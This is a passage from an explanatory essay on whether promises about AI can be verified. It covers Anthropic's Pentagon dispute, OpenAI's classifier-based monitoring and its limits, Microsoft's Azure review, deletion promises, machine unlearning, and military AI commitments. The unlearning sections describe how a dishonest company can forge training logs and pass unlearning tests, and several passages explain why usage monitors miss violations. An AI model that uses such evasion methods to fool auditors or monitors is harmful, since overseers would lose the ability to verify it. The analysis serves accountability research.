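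In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the causes included outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, but Maven contained several AI tools, so the recommendation may not have come from Claude. If these reports are accurate, the Pentagon may have hit the school while fully complying with Anthropic's rule.

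### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, which has won one of the resulting cases and lost the other. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, as ABC News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

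The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges answered the argument about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. The argument and the judges' answer can both be true, because Anthropic had no control over the version of Claude already on the network but would decide what the next version refused to do.

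Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers to the American military now know that they can lose far more than one contract by insisting on a restriction in a usage policy.

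On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

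Meanwhile the Pentagon has replaced Claude. It planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), the BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Neither lawsuit is about whether the Pentagon obeyed the two exceptions while it had Claude, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle that question.

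### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" that Anthropic had refused. It argued that its red lines were nevertheless easier to enforce because it would run the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and could "independently verify" that nobody crossed them.

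Because the model runs only in the cloud, the Pentagon does not get a copy to install on a drone. OpenAI says this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. It does rule out a weapon that carries OpenAI's model and works without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that receives orders by radio. To detect this, OpenAI would have to know what happened to the model's answers after they left the data centre.

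The classifiers are the most useful addition, because they give OpenAI something that Anthropic said it lacked. They could flag a user who asks the model to track a named American, or an account that submits thousands of similar requests about private citizens. They are less useful when the request looks ordinary. A classifier can't determine from "rank these 500 people by how often they travel" whether the people are foreign soldiers or American protesters, or whether an officer will check the ranking before anyone acts on it.

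Rare violations are also hard to distinguish from false alarms. Suppose military users send a million requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would produce about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about ten would be real. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take 21 people working eight-hour days.

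OpenAI's engineers and safety researchers with security clearances could do some of this work. They can ask what a project is for and may notice things that no classifier would. But they depend on the Pentagon for their clearances and for most of what they know about a request's purpose. OpenAI has not published how many cleared staff it has or which records they can read. If they find a violation, secrecy law may prevent them from telling the public, or even most of their colleagues.

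What counts as a violation depends on the contract's wording. Under the terms OpenAI published, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, so it could in principle change the limit. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract gives a date for the weapons directive but cites the surveillance laws only by name, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that later changes to those laws would make no difference.

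After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance to their deal on 2 March. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Sam Altman conceded the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new text forbids the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These changes are real improvements, but they cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and a classifier that checks a user's requests cannot observe the intent behind them.

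On paper, OpenAI has a looser prohibition than Anthropic had, but it has some means of checking compliance, and Anthropic had none. OpenAI can fairly call its checks independent of the Pentagon, at least where the Pentagon does not control the evidence. But the checks are not independent of OpenAI, which has promised the public that nobody will use its technology in these ways. Its assurance that the Pentagon is respecting its red lines is therefore a self-report.

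OpenAI also has reasons not to find or report a violation. It says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would lose the income and might be treated as Anthropic was. The published terms don't require either side to tell the public about a violation. If none is reported for years, the Pentagon may have obeyed the contract, the classifiers may have missed something, or the two sides may have settled a violation in private.

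### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A case from 2025 shows what can happen when outsiders do obtain the evidence. Microsoft says it has refused for more than two decades to provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military was a major customer of its cloud service, Azure. After its staff protested, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to help review the relationship. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or had broken its terms of service. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

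In August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, had used Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked documents and on people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They found that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

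Microsoft ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services for the unit but continued to supply the Israeli military with others, including cybersecurity. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere in August, so Microsoft's enforcement of its policy probably did not end the surveillance.

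The May review was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, though this does not prove that Microsoft was dishonest. Microsoft's statement that it had found no evidence was accurate but gave the public very little information, because the company had looked among its own employees and documents and had not examined what the customer stored.

### Privacy against enforcement

Microsoft did not read the Israeli military's files in the second review either. Smith explained that the company had promised customers not to look at their content, so it could not get information that the *Guardian*'s sources had. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting.

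Microsoft had promised customers that their data was private, and had promised the public that no customer would use its services for mass surveillance. The more strictly it protects customers' privacy, the less it can know about whether they are carrying out mass surveillance. AI developers face the same conflict whenever they offer a business both confidentiality and a strict usage policy.

More monitoring can create new risks. Lawyers, doctors and journalists have good reasons to want a supplier that cannot read their work. A developer that kept every conversation to catch abusers would hold a large store of secrets that thieves could steal and governments could demand. That store would also be useful for the kind of surveillance the developer's policy forbids.

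Microsoft's second review suggests that a supplier can detect some violations without reading its customers' data. The review relied on billing records, internal emails and other business documents, which were enough to show that something was wrong. A supplier can notice that a customer has filled thousands of terabytes, or bought a great deal of speech transcription, without opening any files. But such records can't distinguish recorded phone calls from lawful archives, and they work best when someone has already said where to look. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, might one day show that a checking program was active without revealing the data. For now, most developers must decide how much of their customers' privacy to give up for better enforcement.

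### Licences on open weights

Once a developer lets people download a model's weights, its only control over how they use the model is the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, including some linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

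Reuters knew about ChatBIT because the researchers had described it in an academic paper. Meta had no connection to their computers, could not switch the model off, and had little prospect of enforcing an American licence against a Chinese military institute. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, whose copies it also cannot monitor.

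## Can anyone confirm that data or a model has been deleted?

Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, because it does not know where all the copies are. A company that promises to erase a customer's data has a similar problem inside its own systems. It promises that no copy is left, but evidence that one copy is gone does not show whether others remain.

### Where a copy can survive

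A conversation with a chatbot can end up in at least six kinds of places.

| Place | Why a copy is there | What can go wrong after a deletion request |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | The user may want to reopen the conversation | The app hides the conversation but leaves the record |
| Backups | The company needs them to recover from failures | Old backups still hold the conversation, and restoring one brings it back |
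| Logs | Engineers use them to fix faults and detect abuse | The deletion routine may not cover them |
| Contractors | Outside firms store or label data | The company has to take the contractor's word |
| Derived datasets | Staff make transcripts, summaries or training examples | The copy may no longer carry the user's name, so a search by account misses it |
| Trained model | The company trained on the conversation | Erasing the file does not change the weights |

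Small failure rates add up. Suppose every conversation is stored in the first five places, and a company's deletion routine works 99 per cent of the time in each, independently of the others. The routine then removes all five copies of about 95 per cent of conversations. If users delete a million, about 49,000 would remain in at least one place, even though staff testing any one system would find that deletion nearly always works.

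### Everalbum and Alexa

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had kept them indefinitely. It also alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition automatically for most users, so the company had a possible use for the photos. Former users had no way to tell whether their files had been deleted.

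Amazon told users of its voice assistant, Alexa, that they could delete their voice recordings and location data. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US government alleged that Amazon had deleted the files from some databases and kept them in others. When parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it kept written transcripts. More than 800,000 children used Alexa through their own profiles, and the Federal Trade Commission noted that their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

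Amazon itself apparently did not know at first that its deletions of location data were incomplete. According to the FTC, it discovered the problem in early 2018, took some corrective action in September 2019 and had it fully under control only in early 2022. Its assurances before 2018 may have been honest mistakes, but that defence is much weaker for the following four years. The Department of Justice also alleged that Amazon had failed to tell users when it had not honoured their requests.

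Amazon denied breaking the law but settled for $25 million. Everalbum also settled, so neither set of allegations went to trial. The allegations are still good evidence of broken promises, because the government could demand internal records that customers never see.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI kept deleted conversations because a court ordered it to. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence of how it used their work. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

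OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most businesses that built their own products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise or university versions of ChatGPT, or customers with a zero data retention agreement.

When a user deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from their account as usual, but OpenAI moved a copy into separate storage. This did not break OpenAI's promise as written, because the 30-day deletion rule had always had an exception for legal obligations. OpenAI also announced the order and fought it in court. But users who had relied on deletion within 30 days still lost that protection, and even an honest company could not have given it to them.

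In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, many of them obscure news sites. OpenAI says it keeps the older data in a locked store that only a small, audited legal and security team can open. Users have to trust OpenAI on this, as they did on the original promise.

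In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers 20 million chats, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. OpenAI had said the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so these were not the deleted chats it had saved in 2025.

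The following July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). They alleged that the company had deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

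If the publishers are right about the deleted logs, this is some evidence that OpenAI erases data, though not that it erases every copy of the data users ask it to delete. If they are right about the search tools, outsiders have less reason to trust what OpenAI tells them about the contents of its systems.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention agreements avoid many of these problems. The preservation order did not affect customers who had one. OpenAI says it never logs their requests or the model's answers, so it had nothing to preserve. If a company instead promises to delete data within 30 days, a court, a thief or a curious employee might get at the data before then.

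The term does not apply to every business product. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, choose how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Even for a covered customer, the promise applies only to requests and answers, so the provider can still hold billing records and account details. It also binds only the provider. If a hospital uses an app that sends patients' questions to OpenAI, the app's maker may keep its own copy of every conversation.

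The hospital can read the contract, check its account settings and make sure the app uses only the services the agreement covers. It can also try to retrieve an old conversation through OpenAI's system and confirm that nothing comes back. None of these checks would reveal a log that OpenAI kept for itself. The provider's computers must hold a readable copy of each question, at least briefly, for the model to answer it, and a careless or dishonest provider could save that copy.

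### Removing a record from a trained model

The surest way to remove someone's record from a trained model is to discard the model, delete the record from the training data and train again from the beginning. For a large model, this costs far too much to do every time someone asks. A company can reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only the model whose part contained the record, which costs about a tenth as much if there are ten equal parts.

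Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. In one method, the company records how much each batch of training data changed the weights. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the company reverses the changes from the batches that included it. This is quick but imperfect, because every later training step started from weights that the data had already influenced.

Researchers often measure success by how closely the adjusted model resembles one retrained without the record. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that this comparison is generally impossible to audit. The retrained model usually does not exist, and a company that had made one would not need the adjusted version.

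### Why the weights cannot prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) identified a more basic obstacle, which is that training can produce the same weights with or without a particular record. A standard training step takes a small batch of records, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change.

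Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 10. One record would lower it by 0.2 and another by 0.4, so a batch of the two lowers it by the average, 0.3, to 9.7. A different pair of records, which would lower it by 0.1 and 0.5, has the same effect. Someone who sees the weight go from 10 to 9.7 cannot tell which pair the company used.

Real models have far more weights, which makes a perfect match harder to find, but a close one may be enough. Suppose a customer asks a company to remove her record, and a regulator demands proof. The company submits a log of its training, with every batch and every intermediate version of the weights. The regulator repeats each step and checks that the result is close to the next version in the log. It has to allow small differences because computers don't all round numbers the same way.

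A dishonest company can exploit that tolerance without changing the model. For each batch that included Anna's record, it tries many batches without her record until one has nearly the same effect, then puts that batch in the log instead. The regulator sees a plausible history in which the same model was never trained on Anna's data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they did it with standard models and datasets.

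They conclude that outsiders cannot confirm unlearning from the weights, or even from a complete series of intermediate weights. A company can show at most that it ran a suitable procedure, and an outsider has to examine that procedure to confirm it. They also acknowledge that a forgery that passes one check may fail another. A regulator that could repeat the training more exactly would be harder to fool.

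If another customer happened to supply a record identical to Anna's, one could persuasively argue that nothing of hers is left to remove, since other records could have produced the same model. That argument is weaker after forging, because the company chose the substitute records to imitate the effect of Anna's, and the unchanged model may still be able to repeat her address. The answer also depends on what Anna wants. The model's behaviour matters most if she is worried about it revealing her address. But she may object to the company using her data at all, in which case the way it trained the model matters, and the weights are not a reliable record of that.

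### Testing what the model remembers

Outsiders can also test the model directly. The 2025 survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* divides these tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights.

In one behavioural test, Anna adds an unusual mark to her photos before the company trains on them, so that the model learns to react to the mark. After asking for deletion, she shows the model another marked photo. If the model still reacts, the company has probably not removed her data. If it does not react, the company may have unlearned her photos, or it may have trained the model to ignore the mark while keeping everything else the model learned from them.

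*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises existing checks for requiring data to be marked before training, and for covering only a small set of records chosen in advance. Most people did not mark their photos years ago. The paper proposes a method that works on unaltered data, which is more convenient for customers but may still fail against a company that is trying to cheat.

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted the existing checks into two types and devised a way for a dishonest provider to pass each type while keeping the information it claimed to have removed. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Honest companies can still use the tests to find their own mistakes.

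Some researchers have more recently looked for a standard that outsiders could apply without a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* proposes a statistical check that the model's outputs are independent of the information it should have lost. Combined with a requirement that the model remain useful, this check implies a form of approximate unlearning. If it works in practice, it would help Anna find out what the current model might reveal, but not whether the company had kept her photos or an older copy of the model.

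### Orders to destroy models

Regulators can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by requiring a company to destroy the whole model. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum did this, apparently for the first time. It covered any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021), so nobody has to work out how much a particular photo contributed.

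It can still be unclear which models must be deleted. Suppose a company uses a facial-recognition model trained on customers' photos to label a million new photos, then trains a second model on those labels. The second model has never processed the customers' photos, but it has learned from a model that did. The company could argue that it may keep the second model, and a regulator would need good records of how that model was trained even to notice the issue.

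Amazon's settlement was less drastic. It barred the company from creating or improving products with data that customers had asked it to delete. But the terms the FTC announced did not require Amazon to destroy speech models it had already trained.

A 2026 case shows how little the public may learn even when a company says it has deleted everything. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had not shared the data with third parties and had also deleted any models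 trained on it.

Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The company may have done what it said, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. But it had held the photos for about 12 years, long enough to build several generations of products. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, nobody knows whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

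The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not require anyone to delete data. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* contrasts this with the agency's practice under its previous chair, Lina Khan, when deletion orders were common. Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options were still "on the table" but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

Private lawsuits can also lead to deletion. In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over books the company had downloaded from pirate websites (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Courthouse News adds that Anthropic must destroy the original files within 30 days of the final judgment and certify that it has done so. The requirement does not extend to Anthropic's models. An earlier ruling in the case found that training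 on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that acquiring them from pirate sites was.

These certificates are more credible than ordinary self-reports because a company risks heavier penalties for lying to a regulator or a court than for lying on its website. But a certificate does not make a hidden copy any easier to find. That requires someone to inspect the company's systems, or the company to store its data in a way that limits where usable copies can exist.

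### What partial proofs can establish

**Destroying encryption keys** makes many copies of data unreadable at once. A company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for deletion. Copies in old backups become unreadable too, as long as the encryption is sound. The company then has to account for one key instead of thousands of files.

Deleting the key works only if no copy survives, and a key is so small that anyone with access could write it on a piece of paper. Secure hardware can reduce this risk by generating the key internally and never releasing it. Deleting the key also has no effect on data the company has already decrypted. If the company trained a model on Anna's photos, the model will work just as well after the key is deleted.

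**A proof of secure erasure** shows that a particular device no longer holds its old contents. Suppose an inspector knows that a device can store exactly 64 gigabytes. The inspector fills it with 64 gigabytes of random data, which the device cannot compress, and then asks for a short calculation that depends on all of it. If the device kept one gigabyte of old data, it would have no room for one gigabyte of the new data, and its answer would almost certainly be wrong.

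The inspector has to know the device's capacity and prevent it from getting help from another computer. Even then, the proof covers only that device and cannot rule out copies made before the inspector arrived. It could still be useful when a contractor returns a rented server, or when governments agree to wipe specified machines.

**Quantum certified deletion** comes closest to proving that no other copy exists. The sender encrypts a message partly in the states of quantum particles, which physics prevents the recipient from copying perfectly. The recipient can keep the particles and decrypt the message later with a key, or measure them in a way that destroys the information needed to decrypt it. That measurement produces a certificate that the sender can check. If the certificate is valid, the recipient cannot read the message even after obtaining the key.

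The guarantee applies only if the recipient has not already read the message. The method might suit a company that stores encrypted files for others, if quantum storage becomes practical. A chatbot has to read a conversation to reply to it, and after that the conversation is ordinary data that anyone can copy. The method also cannot confirm the deletion of photos, recordings and chats that companies already hold.

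**Audits of deletion records** need no new technology. An auditor picks past deletion requests at random and looks for the data in the live database, backups and logs. It can also open test accounts, enter unusual phrases, delete them and search for the phrases a month later. The company can make its records harder to falsify by adding a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, and regularly giving the latest fingerprint to the auditor. If the company later changed an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match.

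Suppose the auditor checks 300 random deletion requests and finds no surviving data. If the routine failed 1 per cent of the time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of this result, so the true failure rate is probably lower. But even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 5,000 failures in a million requests. The result also covers only the systems that the auditor searched. An auditor who searched Alexa's audio files but not its database of transcripts could have reported that Amazon had deleted everything.

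## What are governments' own promises about AI worth?

The American government could investigate what Amazon had done with Alexa recordings because it had the legal power to demand the company's records. Few people have that power over the government itself, and no foreign country does.

### Why states are harder to check

A defence ministry can usually hide evidence of a broken promise lawfully, while a company that does so may be breaking the law. An official who reveals the evidence may go to prison. Those who inspect the ministry often work for the same government, and foreign inspectors can't enter a military base unless the host agrees.

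Software makes promises harder to verify because it leaves so little to see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before firing. One drone might send a picture to an officer and wait, while an identical-looking drone attacks anything that matches its list of targets. The difference may be one setting, which the operator can change in minutes.

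Watching an attack may not settle the question either. If a drone hits its target while the enemy is jamming its radio link, nobody is steering it at that moment. But an officer may have chosen the target before the drone lost contact.

| Promise | Status | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023 version) | Internal policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive | Approval and waiver records, mostly secret |
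| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Not legally binding | Whatever each country publishes |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Political statement in both governments' accounts | Command procedures, among any state's best-kept secrets |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions (2026) | Described by an American official on television | None specified |
| Pentagon statement on mass surveillance (2026) | Spokesman's remark | Purchase records and system logs |

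### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The most detailed of these promises is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not define "appropriate".

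The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States is not known to have any.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for more instructions if it cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended.

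Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks for it to find, but autonomous if it searches for any tank of a certain model. The same missile could be used either way, so an outsider who examined it might not know whether it needed approval.

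The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not require the Pentagon to disclose these waivers to the public, and it does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. As Breaking Defense (2023) observed, either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. The Pentagon had therefore either been cautious or repeatedly bypassed its own safeguard. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver when it revised the directive.

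An overseer with clearance could find out which explanation was right. The directive calls for officials to document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt, and one of four named officials has to request any waiver, so people inside the government can partly verify the promise. But the working group that supports the reviewers is limited to federal employees and serving members of the military, so the directive itself gives outsiders no part in the process.

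The Pentagon can also rewrite the promise. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. There is a good argument for updating the directive, because AI has changed greatly since 2023. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a limited update and describes a dispute over what "autonomous weapon" means. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats worry the administration wants to weaken safety rules and human involvement.

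The Pentagon has begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If autonomous weapons become common, the senior review will have much more to do, and officials will be more tempted to waive it.

### Promises between countries

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers agree to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspectors check compliance. Countries are supposed to release information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate to release.

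The first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that countries endorsed that November left this out. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that they agreed on the words.

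Nobody outside either government can check whether the two countries' command systems comply. The promise is still fairly believable, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. A promise that can't be checked can be credible when both sides want the same thing, as when a developer warns a hospital about errors in drug doses. But a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want a system that retaliates without them. The statement also doesn't rule out AI advising the humans. If a program wrongly reports an attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human will make the decision but may rely on the program's report.

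The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is much weaker. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the day after the meeting. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
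- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would apply to a ship's automatic defences against missiles, but the other two probably would not. Under the third, a general could approve an operation in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

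China may well accept the principle. During a visit to Washington in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But one government's account of what another agreed to is weak evidence. After an earlier summit in May, the White House claimed that the two presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. Bessent's versions of the AI promise differ enough that a future dispute might first have to settle what was promised before anyone could ask whether either country had kept it.

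### Who could test the Pentagon's word on surveillance?

During the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and added that this was illegal. He described only what the Pentagon wanted at the time and did not define mass surveillance. If he meant only illegal surveillance, his statement did not cover the bulk purchases of personal data that Amodei had warned about.

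Courts can order the government to stop, but only if someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. They could not show this because the surveillance was secret. A special court supervises some foreign-intelligence surveillance, usually hearing only from the government, but agencies generally do not need its permission to buy data from a company.

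**The Pentagon's inspector general** is better placed because the office's investigators can read classified records and question staff. They could compare the department's data purchases with the logs of its AI systems. However, the Secretary of Defense can block an investigation on national security grounds if he explains why to Congress afterward. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, when he dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general too.

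**Congressional committees** are independent of the Pentagon and control its budget. They can summon officials, demand documents and change the rules. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend Directive 3000.09 to the use of AI in planning missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate panel has approved its own rules (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

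But a committee can learn the truth without being able to tell the public. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it.

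An inspector general or a committee could therefore test Parnell's statement, at least in part. Unless one of them does and publishes the result, nobody outside the government can tell whether the statement is true.

### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when countries make a much more solemn promise without a way to check it. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they had. The convention has no inspection regime, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

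The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. This was a good disguise because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the laboratory, but some respected scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and outsiders could not investigate freely.

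The secret came out mainly because people disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything. In 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. That year, Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and revealed more. Scientists later showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

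The United States largely kept its promise. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks within a few years. A Senate committee discovered in 1975 that people at the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order. But Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. The Soviet Union could not verify that the United States had kept its word, so the American promise did not reassure the people building the Soviet Union's own weapons.

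### A treaty with inspectors

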